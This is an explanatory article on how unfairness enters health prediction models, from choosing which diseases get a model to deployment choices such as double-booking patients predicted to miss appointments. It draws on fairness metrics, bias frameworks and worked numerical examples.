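# How unfairness enters health AI at each stage, from choosing the problem to deployment

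## How a health prediction model is built and how unfairness is measured

Hospitals, insurers and public health services use machine-learning models to estimate which patients are ill, will become ill or will soon need help. A machine-learning model is a formula that a computer fits to past records, whereas older tools followed rules written by experts. Some models analyse X-rays, and others rank patients for a service that cannot reach everybody. Research on fairness in health AI examines whether such models serve some groups of patients worse than others (women, say, or Black patients, or people on low incomes) and why. Researchers have proposed causes at every stage, from the choice of disease to the way a nurse responds to an alert. It is less clear whether these are separate causes or one social inequality that shows up in several places. The answer affects which remedies will work,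 since a hospital whose model predicts the wrong thing will not fix it by collecting better records.

### Building a score for extra nursing support

*Developing clinical prediction models* (Efthimiou, Seo and colleagues, 2024) describes a clinical prediction model as a tool that forecasts a future health outcome from facts known at the start, to help someone make a medical decision. The simplest models fit on a card, such as the simplified HOSPITAL score, which is a points table. A Swiss trial uses this score to select patients for a test of whether nurse-led support after discharge reduces readmissions within 30 days. According to the trial's protocol, *Effectiveness of Transition Care Intervention Targeted to High-Risk Patients to Reduce Readmissions*, a patient gets one point each for low haemoglobin, low sodium and an urgent admission, two for cancer, two for a stay of eight days or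 more, and up to five for hospital admissions in the previous year. Someone who came in urgently, stayed nine days and had three admissions in the previous year scores five.

Machine learning replaces the fixed points with weights that a computer calculates from past patients' data. Po, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Thirty-Day Readmission Risk Stratification at Hospital Discharge*, built such a model at a hospital in Taiwan, and their account is unusually frank about what went wrong.

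The team wanted to help discharge nurses, who have limited time, decide whom to follow up. They took 41,935 hospital stays that ended in 2017 or 2018 and removed the 964 in which the patient died. The records had no stable patient number, so a person who came back four times looks like several unrelated people. A field that seemed to hold earlier readmissions was blank in 99.9% of cases, so the team lacked a variable similar to the most heavily weighted item on the Swiss card.

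The model's features, the recorded information it takes as input, were age band, sex, length of stay, broad diagnosis group and where the patient went after discharge. They did not include whether anyone at home could help with medicines. Po and colleagues point out that such facts may be recorded in nurses' notes rather than in administrative fields.

The team next defined the label, the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict. Here it was readmission to the same hospital within 30 days for any reason. A patient who went to a different hospital therefore counts as a success, while one who came back for a scheduled treatment counts as a failure. During revision, the team found that they had counted only returns on days 15 to 30, and correcting this raised the readmission rate from 9.7% to 20.8%. The nurses want to know who needs support, so even the corrected label is a proxy, a recorded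 quantity that stands in for the one of interest. A proxy can be less accurate for one group than another, as happened when developers of a US care programme used future cost to stand for health need.

During training, the computer adjusts the formula until its predictions fit the labels. Po and colleagues trained their model on 19,890 stays from 2017 and tested it on 21,081 from 2018. They used the AUROC to measure how well the model ranks patients. The AUROC is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient who returned above a randomly chosen patient who did not. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The model reached 0.816, but much of that came from recognising planned care. When the team left out stays marked as planned and retrained the model, the AUROC fell to 0.726.

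A predicted risk affects care only after someone sets a threshold, the value above which a patient gets different treatment. The team set three thresholds based on workload, so that about half of patients would fall in the lowest tier and 5% in the highest. In the 2018 records, 6.5% of the lowest tier returned, compared with 81.1% of the highest. The team suggests routine follow-up for the lowest tier and a review by several professions for the highest. The last step is to use the model in care, which has not happened yet. Clinicians never saw the scores, so nobody knows whether acting on them would help.

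The team compared performance between groups of patients, which researchers call a subgroup audit. The AUROC was 0.861 for patients under 65 and 0.751 for older patients. For patients who went on to a care facility, it was 0.539, hardly better than the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

### The five stages

*Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (Chen, Pierson and colleagues, 2021) groups such steps into a pipeline of five stages: problem selection, data collection, outcome definition, model building and deployment. Features, training and thresholds all belong to model building. Other divisions exist, such as the one in *AI-driven healthcare* (Chinta, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which has three parts (before, during and after training).

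Chen and colleagues illustrate their pipeline with the deaths of Black mothers in the United States, who die at about three times the rate of white mothers. The gap persisted in 2024, when the rates were 44.8 deaths per 100,000 live births for Black women and 14.2 for white women (Hoyert, 2026, *Maternal Mortality Rates in the United States, 2024*). Those rates are based on 212 and 254 deaths, so they vary from year to year, and death certificates may contain errors. But in every year from 2018 on, the Black rate was roughly two and a half to three and a half times the white rate.

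Unfairness enters at problem selection because researchers have studied maternal death too little. At data collection, the quality and quantity of records may differ between hospitals, and hospitals that serve many Black patients have higher rates of maternal complications. At outcome definition, a general label for maternal complications may leave out conditions that particularly affect Black mothers, such as fibroids. At model building, a model may fail to account for the effects of social bias. Chen and colleagues infer these effects from a finding that Black mothers in the richest parts of Brooklyn fare worse than white, Hispanic and Asian mothers in the poorest. At deployment, a hospital with many Black patients may adopt a biased score and so turn the disadvantage into automatic policy.

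This illustration does not involve a model. The Brooklyn finding would hold even if nobody had ever trained one, and it becomes a fault of model building only if some choice by the developers makes matters worse. The five stages are a good guide to where to look for unfairness, but they do not alone establish that there are five different kinds of unfairness.

### A difference, an injustice and a harm that a model does

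This literature runs together several ideas, including health inequality and health inequity. *Writing about health inequality* (Bergen, Kirkby and colleagues, 2025) follows the World Health Organization (WHO) in defining health inequality as a measured difference in health between parts of a population. Health inequity is a difference that is unfair, avoidable or remediable. Measurement alone can't establish that a difference is inequitable. Someone also has to show why it arose and make a value judgement, and people with different values may disagree. Equality is sometimes inequitable too. If one ward's patients are much sicker than another's, giving both wards the same number of nurse visits leaves the sicker ward with too few.

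*Scoping review of the World Health Organization's underlying equity discourses* collects objections that "avoidable" in the WHO definition could mean technically, financially or morally avoidable, and that it leaves open who should do the avoiding. Most writers on health AI offer no definition at all. In *Recommended guidelines concerning artificial intelligence and health equity*, Efird, Park and colleagues (2026) reviewed 166 articles on AI and health equity and found that only 22 (13%) defined health equity. Nearly two thirds of the articles were commentaries, editorials or opinion pieces, which may partly explain the omission. Without a stated definition, two authors who both call for equitable AI may want different things.

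The third idea is a difference that a model causes or worsens. Suppose that Black patients return to hospital more often than white patients. That is an inequality, and most people would also call it an inequity if the reason is that poor districts lack follow-up clinics. The model causes harm only when the hospital starts using its scores to assign nurse visits and Black patients, who used to get as many visits as equally sick white patients, get fewer.

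A model should be compared with whatever the hospital did before, which may have been poor. The Taiwanese hospital already had a rule-based flag for high risk, and 24.5% of the patients it flagged came back, against 19.6% of those it did not. Even a model with visible faults could improve on that. But an accurate model can widen a gap if the help it directs goes to people who were already well served. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) conclude more generally that fairness depends on what happens to patients when somebody acts on the predictions, and is not a property of the model itself.

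### Four measures and why they conflict

Outcomes after deployment take years to collect, so most studies instead compare a model's errors between groups. They mostly use four measures. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are ill, and a model flags 160 patients, 80 of whom are ill.

Sensitivity, also called the true positive rate (TPR), is the share of ill patients whom the model flags (80 of 100, or 80%). The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of well patients whom it flags (80 of 900, or about 9%). The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who are ill (80 of 160, or 50%). Calibration, which needs no threshold, is how closely predicted risks match actual outcomes. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% turn out to have the disease. Requiring any one of these measures to be equal across groups gives a standard of fairness.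 In *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models*, Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues (2025) sort these standards into two families, one concerned with error rates and the other with whether a given prediction means the same thing for everybody.

A model generally cannot meet all of these criteria, though each sounds reasonable. Suppose the disease is three times as common in a second group, while sensitivity and PPV stay the same.

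| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Ill | 100 | 300 |
| Ill and flagged | 80 | 240 |
| Well and flagged | 80 | 240 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% |
| PPV | 50% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 80 of 900 = 9% | 240 of 700 = 34% |

A well person in group B is almost four times as likely to get a false alarm. Nobody designed the model to do this; the counts leave no other possibility. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, put the relation into one equation, where p is the share of the group that is ill:

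FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

If p is the share of a group that is ill, the ill patients whom the model flags make up p × TPR of the group. For each of them, the model also flags (1 − PPV)/PPV well patients. Multiplying the two gives the false alarms as a share of the whole group, and dividing by 1 − p gives them as a share of the well patients, which is the false positive rate. If PPV and TPR are equal across groups but p differs, the false positive rates must differ.

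A developer can choose which measure will differ between the groups. Lowering group B's false positive rate to 9% while keeping PPV at 50% would reduce sensitivity in that group from 80% to about 21%, so the model would miss most of the people who are ill. If the developer instead keeps both error rates equal across the groups, PPV in group B rises to 79%, and a flagged patient in group B is much more likely to be ill than a flagged patient in the other group. The conflict also arises when disease rates differ less. *Predictably unequal* (Paulus and Kent, 2020) gives the example of two groups with rates of 20% and 30%, and a test with 80% sensitivity and a 20% false positive rate in both. A positive result then means a 50% chance of the outcome in the first group and about 63% in the second.

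The same conflict arises with calibration. Paulus and Kent note that when two groups have different outcome rates, no single threshold gives a well-calibrated model both the same sensitivity and the same false positive rate in each group. Chouldechova explains that calibration doesn't guarantee equal PPV either, because PPV averages over everyone above the threshold and one group may have more of its members far above it. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) mentions the exception in a footnote. A model that predicts perfectly has no errors, so its error rates can't differ between groups, but no clinical model comes close to perfect prediction.

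The argument started outside medicine in 2016, when reporters at ProPublica found that COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending, wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. The company replied that a high score meant the same likelihood of reoffending in both groups. Chouldechova showed that both findings were correct. Because recorded reoffending rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, a score with the same meaning in both groups was bound to wrongly rate Black defendants as high risk more often.

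Which measure matters most depends on what happens to the people who are flagged. Unlike defendants, who want a low score, patients competing for a nurse's time want a high one. Paulus and Kent class this sort of rationing among the cases where fairness matters most, because giving one patient a place means refusing another. In such a service, a false alarm does the flagged patient little harm, though it uses up a visit that somebody else needed, while a patient the model misses goes without support. Sensitivity therefore deserves more attention, provided that the label is sound.

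Error rates can mislead when the records miss people who needed care. Wang, Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models*, applied common readmission scores to 10.6 million hospital discharges in Maryland and Florida. In Florida, 17.1% of stays by Black patients led to an unplanned return, against 13.9% for white patients. One widely used score, the LACE index, flagged 40% of the Black patients who returned and 29% of the white patients who did, with false positive rates of 18% and 12%. Wang and colleagues think it would probably be wrong to conclude from these rates that the score neglects white patients and directs unneeded help to Black patients. The Black patients had more long-term illnesses and longer stays, and some of those counted as false positives may have needed a hospital but not gotten to one. Discharge records cannot confirm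 this because they only include visits that took place. A hospital that cut support to Black patients because of the false positive rate could be taking it from the sicker group.

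## What it takes for two sources of unfairness to be distinct

The gap that Wang and colleagues found in Florida could come from the score, from the discharge records or from unequal access to hospitals. Phrases such as "biased data" do little to separate these possibilities, since one phrase can cover several faults and two phrases can describe the same one. A source of unfairness is distinct from the others if it meets three tests:

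- It can harm a group of patients even when every other stage of the pipeline is faultless.
- It leaves its own trace in the evidence, so that some measurement comes out differently under this fault than under another.
- Its remedy fails against the other faults.

The first test excludes anything that only makes another fault worse. The other two are practical, because a hospital has to know which cause to correct. It cannot know this if no measurement can separate the two causes, and it has no reason to separate them if the same remedy fixes both.

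None of the tests depends on where a fault came from. A district with too few clinics may produce few records, leave illnesses undiagnosed and have nobody free to answer alerts. Those would be three distinct sources with one origin, and someone who believes that a single social inequality lies behind all unfairness in health AI can accept that. The practical disagreement is over whether opening clinics would be enough. Opening them would not correct a model already trained on the old records.

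### Why more data helps one model and not another

*A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) describes two hypothetical colleagues whose problems look the same. One has built a system that detects smiles in photographs, and it misses women's smiles more often than men's. She adds pictures of women until there are as many as there are of men, and the system gets better at recognising women's smiles. The other has a model that predicts which job candidates are suitable, trained on people's ratings of candidates. It rates women as suitable much less often than men. He also collects many more examples of women, but the model's results don't change.

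The smile detector had too few examples. The job model had a faulty label, because it learned to predict somebody's opinion of a candidate instead of the candidate's qualifications, and each new record carried the same prejudice. In the published version, *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, Suresh and Guttag (2021) replace the smile detector with a model that misses more heart attacks in women than in men, and more records of women again help. In a real hospital, the diagnosis of a heart attack is also somebody's judgement, so that model could easily have both faults.

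Suresh and Guttag explain the difference by writing the pipeline as a series of functions. X stands for the features that developers would ideally know, and Y stands for the true outcome.

- The sampling function, s, selects which members of the population enter the dataset.
- The measuring functions, r and t, turn X into recorded features and Y into a recorded label.
- The learned model, f, predicts the recorded label from the recorded features.
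- The decision function, h, combines the prediction with whatever else the staff know and produces a decision.

In the Taiwanese example, s limited the data to stays at one hospital in 2017, and t used return to that hospital within 30 days as a stand-in for needing support at home.

Fixing the sampling step, s, cannot fix the labeling step, t, because every added patient is still labeled by t. Suppose that doctors diagnose only two thirds of the ill patients in some group. In a dataset with 300 of those ill patients, 200 are recorded as ill and 100 are not. Doubling the sample raises those numbers to 400 and 200, so the model learns the same wrong rate with more precision. Similarly, better labels would not help the smile detector, which needs more pictures of women. Suresh and Guttag point out that people who collect more data to fix a model are assuming, usually without saying so, that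 r and t are acceptable.

The 2019 version lists six sources of harm and the 2021 version seven. Representation bias belongs to s, measurement bias to r and t, and deployment bias to h. Two more belong to f. Aggregation bias arises when one model serves groups that need different ones, and learning bias arises when a technical choice in training widens a gap. Evaluation bias arises when developers test the model on unsuitable data or with unsuitable measures. Historical bias arises even if sampling and measurement are perfect, because the world is unjust. In 2019 Suresh and Guttag treated it as a problem with r and t. By 2021 they had moved it to the distribution of X and Y in the whole population, before any function has acted, so no stage of the pipeline produces it. It is the closest thing in their framework to a single underlying inequality.

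Suresh and Guttag say that their categories are not mutually exclusive, since one application can suffer from any combination. The sources can still be distinct, just as a patient can have two different diseases at once. A more serious difficulty is that some of the sources are connected. For example, making a model more compact tends to reduce accuracy most on rare kinds of case, and Suresh and Guttag accept that collecting more examples of those cases could also help. Learning bias therefore does not clearly pass the test of needing a different remedy. Aggregation bias passes more clearly, because a blood-sugar measure can mean different things in different ethnic groups, so a single model may suit none of them even when the data include equal numbers from each.

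### Four faults among 300 ill patients

Suppose groups A and B each contain 300 people with the same disease. In group A, doctors have diagnosed all 300, a model flags 270 of them, and staff help all 270. In group B, staff help only 180 people. At least three different faults could produce that number.

The developers had too few records from group B, so the model detects only 60% of that group's ill patients. The diagnoses are complete, and staff act on every alert.

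**Missing diagnoses.** Doctors never diagnosed 100 of group B's 300 ill patients. The model finds 90% of the diagnosed patients and none of the undiagnosed ones. This assumes that the undiagnosed patients look different in the records, perhaps because they seldom see a doctor. If they looked like the diagnosed patients, the model would flag some of them, and an audit would count these as false alarms.

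**Unanswered alerts.** The diagnoses are complete and the model flags 270 people in each group, but staff act on only two thirds of the alerts for group B.

The table shows what three checks would find, leaving out false alarms.

| | Flagged, of recorded cases | Flagged, of all ill patients | Alerts acted on | Helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 270 of 300 (90%) | 270 of 300 (90%) | 270 of 270 (100%) | 270 |
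| Group B, too little data | 180 of 300 (60%) | 180 of 300 (60%) | 180 of 180 (100%) | 180 |
| Group B, missing diagnoses | 180 of 200 (90%) | 180 of 300 (60%) | 180 of 180 (100%) | 180 |
| Group B, unanswered alerts | 270 of 300 (90%) | 270 of 300 (90%) | 180 of 270 (67%) | 180 |

The column for recorded cases is an ordinary subgroup audit, which uses the hospital's existing diagnoses. Of the three faults, it reveals only the lack of data. Filling in the column for all ill patients requires new tests on a sample from both groups, including people recorded as healthy. The column for alerts requires a log of what staff did after each one. Each fault produces a different pattern across the three checks, which is the trace that the second test requires.

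A remedy for one case doesn't fix the others either. Adding records from group B might let the model in the first case reach 270 people. In the second case, where diagnoses are missing, the new records would also lack a third of cases, so even a model that found every recorded case would reach only 200. In the third, where alerts go unanswered, a perfect model would flag all 300 people, but staff would still help only 200. Persuading staff to respond would not help in the first two cases, because they already act on every alert.

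Now suppose that the hospital has corrected all this and helps 270 people in each group. Group B also has 300 people with a second disease, which is rare in group A and for which nobody has built a model. This fourth fault would leave every column of the table blank, since there are no predictions to audit and no alerts to follow, and none of the other three remedies would fix it. To find it, somebody would have to compare the diseases that burden each group with the diseases that have a model. Nobody in group B is worse off than before, so the harm is relative to group A, whose main disease has a model.

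In practice, faults can occur together, and then their effects multiply. If group B had the first three at once, doctors would diagnose 200 of its 300 ill patients, the model would flag 120 of those, and staff would help 80. Correcting the lack of data would then help 40 more people, compared with 90 if that were the only fault. The faults are still distinct, but none accounts for a fixed share of the gap, which complicates methods that attribute a gap to its causes.

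### Faults that are hard to tell apart

The example separates the faults cleanly because it stipulates the facts. In practice, a detection rate of 60% could have causes other than a shortage of records. The developers may have pooled groups that needed separate models, or the disease may be harder to detect in group B. *No Fair Lunch* (2023), a paper on medical imaging, notes that when a disease presents differently in different groups, it may not be equally predictable in all of them. A performance gap alone is therefore a poor measure of bias. If retraining with more records from group B closed the gap, that would be better evidence of a shortage than the gap itself.

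According to *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records* (2026), bias enters health records through data collection, coding, test ordering, care delivery and billing, and the effects are partly mixed together.

Mathematics can sometimes distinguish two faults that look alike. In *How to be fair?*, Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024) compared label bias, which changes the recorded outcome of some people, with selection bias, which keeps some people out of the dataset. Suppose that either fault affects a random third of group B's ill patients, and let p be the true risk for patients in that group with a given set of features. If doctors record the affected patients as healthy, the recorded risk is two thirds of p, so true risks of 30% and 90% appear as 20% and 60%. If the affected patients are missing from the dataset, the odds, p/(1 − p), fall by a third, and the same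 true risks appear as about 22% and 86%. The two faults differ most for patients who are almost certain to be ill. Label bias caps the recorded risk at about 67% for any set of features, while selection bias leaves the recorded risk of these patients close to 100%.

This trace is less clear in real data. A low ceiling on recorded risk may only mean that the features predict poorly, and the calculation assumes that doctors miss severe and mild cases equally often. Favier and colleagues also show that many error rates can fit the same dataset. Establishing how many diagnoses are missing therefore requires testing people as well as examining the records.

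Two faults can hide each other. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) gives an example, applied here to a group of 1,200 people, 300 of whom are ill. The dataset omits two thirds of the well people, and half of the ill people are wrongly labeled as well. That leaves 600 people, 150 of them recorded as ill. The recorded rate is 25%, the same as the true rate, so checking the group's overall disease rate would reveal neither fault.

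Blum and Stangl also provide the best objection to the test of remedies, because they found one remedy that corrects two faults. They studied a training rule that requires the model to have equal sensitivity in both groups, as measured on the faulty records. They proved that this rule recovers the best possible model whether ill people in the disadvantaged group are missing from the data, have the wrong label, or both. A stricter rule, which also requires equal false positive rates, corrects for the missing people but not the wrong labels.

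However, the proof depends on strong assumptions: both groups have the same true rate of illness, the errors fall at random, the data are unlimited, and the disadvantaged group is not too large. The assumption about equal rates often fails in medicine. Even when all the assumptions hold, the rule compensates for the faults without removing them, and the undiagnosed patients remain undiagnosed. Therefore, if a remedy works on one fault and fails on another, the faults differ, but a remedy that works on both does not prove that they are the same.

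### Three, five or six stages

Researchers disagree about how many stages there are. Arias-Duart, Cardello and Cortés (2025), in *Bias by Design?*, compared nine papers and found general agreement on three places where bias can begin: data, model development and implementation. Five of the nine add an earlier stage for formulating the problem, and two add monitoring after deployment. *Physicians’ and Machine Learning Researchers’ Perspectives on Ethical Issues*, an interview study, also has three phases, but starts with problem formulation, followed by algorithm development and clinical implementation.

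Lists of the same length can differ a good deal. *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* (Drukker, Chen and colleagues, 2023) has five steps, the same number as Chen and colleagues' pipeline, but begins with data collection and includes separate steps for annotating the data and evaluating the model. It identifies 29 sources of bias, many of which can affect more than one step. *A survey on bias in machine learning research* (Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski, 2023) has six stages, from the literature review to publication, and identifies more than forty sources.

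Much of this disagreement is harmless. The US care programme that used cost as a proxy for health need is an example. Gichoya, Thomas and colleagues (2023), in *AI pitfalls and what not to do*, discuss it under defining the task. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) classes it as measurement bias, and Favier and colleagues call it label bias. In the five-stage pipeline it would belong to outcome definition. The fault is the same under each heading, and so is the remedy, which is to predict something closer to health need.

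It matters more when a list leaves something out. A hospital that used Drukker and colleagues' steps as a checklist would start with the data for a model that someone had already decided to build, so the checklist wouldn't prompt it to ask about the disease in group B that has no model. Definitions can also leave things out. Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski count only systematic errors as bias, which excludes real differences between groups, however unfair, and therefore historical bias as Suresh and Guttag now define it.

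Faults can also be sorted by mechanism. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) distinguishes differences in how common a disease is, in how it presents, and in how people or software label it. If clinics in one area refer patients for ultrasound later than clinics elsewhere, their scans will show more advanced disease. That is a difference in presentation, although it began with a referral policy before anyone collected data for a model. These categories fit the three tests better than stages do, because each mechanism may need its own remedy. But they describe only datasets, so they don't cover an alert that goes unanswered or a model that was never built.

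A good list also doesn't make people good at diagnosis. In *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness*, Black, Naidu and colleagues (2023) gave 37 students who had all taken a machine-learning course a 45-minute lecture on how choices at each stage can cause harm. The students then chose an application and tried to explain a harm in it. They struggled to match harms to plausible causes, and causes to plausible remedies. Several teams blamed "biased data" and proposed collecting more. One group attributed a racial disparity in a child-welfare tool to the tool having only three categories for race, though the researchers saw no plausible way this could have caused the disparity.

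## Problem selection: which health needs get a model

The example of groups A and B ended with a disease for which nobody had built a model. That was a fault in problem selection, the stage at which someone chooses a health need, the population with that need, and the action a prediction will trigger. The Taiwanese team, for instance, chose support after discharge, the patients of one hospital, and closer follow-up for those at highest risk.

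A subgroup audit cannot detect a poor choice of problem, because patients without a model have no error rates to compare. A US hospital could run ten models, each equally accurate for Black and white patients, and have none for sickle cell disease, which is more common in Black patients. All ten models would pass their audits, but patients with sickle cell disease would go without the help a model would have given them.

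### What medical research already neglects

Most of the evidence on problem selection concerns medical research in general. In their 2021 review, Chen and colleagues reported that 26 diseases linked to poverty made up 14% of the global burden of disease but received 1.3% of the world's spending on health research and development. They also reported that the US National Institutes of Health spent 3.4 times as much per affected person on cystic fibrosis, which is more common in white patients, as on sickle cell disease, another inherited disease of similar severity. For some conditions, researchers do not know how many people are affected. Estimates for endometriosis, a painful disease in which tissue like the womb's lining grows outside the womb, range from 1% to 10%.

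Chen and colleagues think research topics depend partly on who does the research. The NIH is less likely to fund proposals from Black scientists than from white scientists, and a higher fraction of Black scientists' proposals concern the health of communities and populations. If those proposals are rejected more often, these topics get less funding. These two facts alone don't show how much of the funding gap comes from the topic and how much from the treatment of the applicant.

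*Global distribution of research efforts, disease burden* (Schmallenbach, Bley and colleagues, 2025) provides a more recent and much larger comparison. It matches 8.6 million papers from 1999 to 2021 with disease burden in the same years, measured in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), which count years of life lost to illness, disability or early death. For each of 16 groups of diseases, it compares the share of the world's papers with the share of the world's DALYs. Cancer and neurological disorders had a larger share of papers than of DALYs, while heart disease, respiratory infections, and maternal and newborn conditions had a smaller one.

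The overall mismatch between research and disease burden fell by about half between 1999 and 2019. This was because infectious disease declined in the regions where it was concentrated, while research priorities barely changed. When Schmallenbach and colleagues recalculated the mismatch with each disease's share of research held at its 1999 level, it fell by almost the same amount, but it did not fall at all when they held disease burden constant instead. They project that the mismatch will grow by about a third over the next two decades, and faster if the United States withdraws public money from international research.

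Covid-19 was an exception. The share of papers on respiratory infections and tuberculosis rose from 3% in 2019 to between 12% and 14% in the next two years, so researchers can change direction quickly when a disease also threatens rich countries.

*Attention to Local Health Burden and the Global Disparity of Health Research*, a 2014 study, suggests why research priorities usually stay the same. An extra 10 million DALYs from a disease within a country was associated with roughly 70% more papers, whereas the same burden spread across the world was associated with at most 5% more. Researchers mostly study what makes people ill where they work, and they mostly work in rich countries. According to *Exploring why global health needs are unmet by research efforts*, high-income countries produce close to 80% of health papers but bear 10% of the disease burden.

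A disease's share of the total disease burden is only a rough guide to how much research it deserves. Some diseases already have a cheap treatment, and patients need clinics that stock it more than they need more research. This caution applies less to a disease like sickle cell, where funding per patient is compared with that for a similar disease.

### Where the AI tools are

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of the AI-enabled medical devices it has authorised for sale. Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 authorisations between September 1995 and June 2026. Radiology accounted for 1,230 (76.2%), cardiovascular medicine for 154, neurology for 73, and obstetrics and gynaecology for five. Radiology's share has fallen from 85.7% in 2020–2022 to 76.8% since the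 start of 2023, although the number of radiology devices is still rising.

These figures group devices by FDA review panel rather than by disease. Software that reads mammograms counts as radiology, although it mainly serves women. About a quarter of the entries are scanners and other imaging equipment with AI features, which may be useful for many diseases. The list shows that developers favour images, but we can't tell from it alone which patients lack AI tools for their conditions.

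*Disparities in clinical studies of AI enabled applications from a global perspective* (Yang, Nair and colleagues, 2024) found 159 published clinical studies in which an AI tool influenced patients' care. Of these, 74.0% took place in high-income countries, and only one study was in a low-income country, Mozambique.

Yang and colleagues also looked at participants' sex. Of the 146 studies that reported it, 15 had a severe imbalance, meaning that the less numerous sex was at most 30% as large as the other, and 53 had a moderate one. Men were the majority in eight of the 15 and women in seven, and some of those imbalances reflected the disease, such as sleep apnoea, which is more common in men. This is weak evidence that AI research neglects women. The team also left out studies of diseases that affect only one sex. Even equal enrolment in the remaining studies would therefore not show whether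 researchers build models for conditions such as endometriosis, which is the question that matters most for problem selection.

*The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (Rokach, 2026) used language models to identify and classify 8,532 AI studies registered on ClinicalTrials.gov by the end of April 2026. Africa had 2.2% of the studies and South Asia had 1.0%. Infectious diseases accounted for 1.5%. The regional pattern agrees with Yang and colleagues' smaller sample, but the counts by specialty call for more caution. Ear, nose and throat medicine had the most studies, 1,994, ahead of cancer, although the FDA's list contains only one device in that field. Rokach attributes the high count to tools that work with endoscopes, but errors in the automatic classification could explain some of it.

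Rokach also concludes that several specialties have too few trials for the burden of their diseases, but does not calculate that burden. Few studies compare AI research with disease burden. *Global Evolution of Research in Artificial Intelligence in Health and Medicine* (2019) compared the number of AI papers with DALYs and described itself as the first study to do so. It also noted a shift of attention from infectious to non-communicable diseases. A year-by-year analysis like the one by Schmallenbach and colleagues, restricted to AI, would show whether AI research matches the burden of disease better or worse than other research does.

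*An Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in NIH-Funded Research* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) used a language model to sort 58,746 NIH projects from the 2025 financial year. The model classed 9,363 as AI projects, of which 19.4% concerned cancer and 5.7% concerned health disparities or minority health. The paper calls the 5.7% a severe underrepresentation but gives no comparable figure for the NIH's other projects. If about 2,800 of the 49,383 projects without AI also fell into this category, the share would be the same in both groups, and AI would not have added to the neglect. The categories also overlap, since a project on unequal survival from cancer could reasonably go under either.

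### Double-booking or a lift to the clinic

Even when developers choose a real need and the right population, they can choose a harmful way to act on the model's predictions. Missed appointments are the best-studied example. They leave staff idle and delay diagnoses, so many clinics want to know which patients are likely to miss one. A clinic can use that prediction to double-book the patient's slot, or to find out what is keeping the patient away and offer help.

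Shanklin, Samorani and colleagues (2022), in *Ethical Redress of Racial Inequities in AI*, explain how double-booking works. A model estimates each patient's chance of attending, and a scheduling program arranges the day to keep down a weighted total of patients' waiting time, staff idle time and overtime. If two patients who share a slot each have a 90% chance of attending, both will turn up 81% of the time and one will have to wait. At 60% each, both will turn up only 36% of the time. The program therefore puts the patients least likely to attend into the shared slots, or straight after them, where any delay spills over. Patients with reliable transport and flexible jobs are more likely to attend, so they get the slots in which nobody waits.

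In the United States, Black patients are more likely to miss appointments, largely because they are more likely to have low incomes. Samorani, Harris and colleagues (2021), in *Overbooked and Overlooked*, studied a large specialty clinic with this pattern. Standard scheduling methods made the clinic's Black patients wait about 30% longer than its other patients. The team then tried four changes, and Shanklin and colleagues report the results. Here, a schedule's quality is higher when the total of waiting, idle time and overtime is lower.

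| Scheduling method | Extra wait for Black patients | Loss of schedule quality |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: individual predictions, lowest total cost | About 30% | None (baseline) |
| Assume the same chance of attending for everyone | None | 14% |
| Leave income-related features out of the model | 10% | 4% |
| Minimise the wait of the individuals expected to wait longest | 8% | 4% |
| Minimise the wait of the racial group expected to wait longest | Not significant | 1% |

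The last row keeps the original model, so predictions are exactly as accurate as before for Black patients and for everyone else. A subgroup audit would therefore give the same result for the schedule with a 30% gap and the schedule with almost none. Leaving out features such as postcode and employment worked less well, because a patient's record of missed visits carries much of the same information. The unfairness came from the objective the clinic set for the scheduling program. That objective passes the three tests for a distinct source: the harm occurs with an accurate model, it appears in waiting times and not in error rates, and better predictions would not remove it.

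These results come from one clinic, and the method that worked best uses each patient's race, which some clinics will hesitate to use. The method also only distributes waiting time more fairly, and does not help patients who have no way of getting to the clinic.

Two hospitals could use the same software for predicting missed appointments for opposite purposes. *Predicting pediatric diagnostic imaging patient no-show and extended wait-times* describes models built at a children's hospital in Toronto so that scheduling staff could offer accommodations to families likely to miss a scan. *Bringing Precision to Pediatric Care* describes a model that also predicts children's missed appointments, but for "strategic double booking".

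The choice of action also changes how much harm an error does. Suppose a model flags 160 patients and 80 of them miss their appointments. If the clinic double-books their appointments, the 80 who come may find somebody else in their slot. If it offers transport, those 80 get an offer they may not need. The same false positive rate could therefore be a serious injustice with double-booking and a modest expense with transport.

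The argument for double-booking is that empty slots hurt patients too. A clinic that stops overbooking sees fewer people each day, and the longer waits may be hardest on those who already struggle to get care. Providing transport also costs money and helps only when transport is the obstacle. *Exploring potential barriers in equitable access to pediatric diagnostic imaging* lists patients' behaviour, unexpected circumstances and barriers to access among the reasons for missed visits, and notes that some clinics have responded with fines. Clinics cannot tell from a no-show prediction why a patient will miss a visit.

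Double-booking could also make no-show predictions come true. The Regulatory Review's *Patient Versus Algorithm* (2023) discusses a tool from Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, that used past missed visits as an input and apparently encouraged clinics to double-book low-income patients. A patient who waits too long in a double-booked slot may skip the next visit, which raises the predicted risk and leads to more double-booking. This cycle is plausible, but Samorani and colleagues measured waiting times and did not check whether the patients who waited longest later stopped coming.

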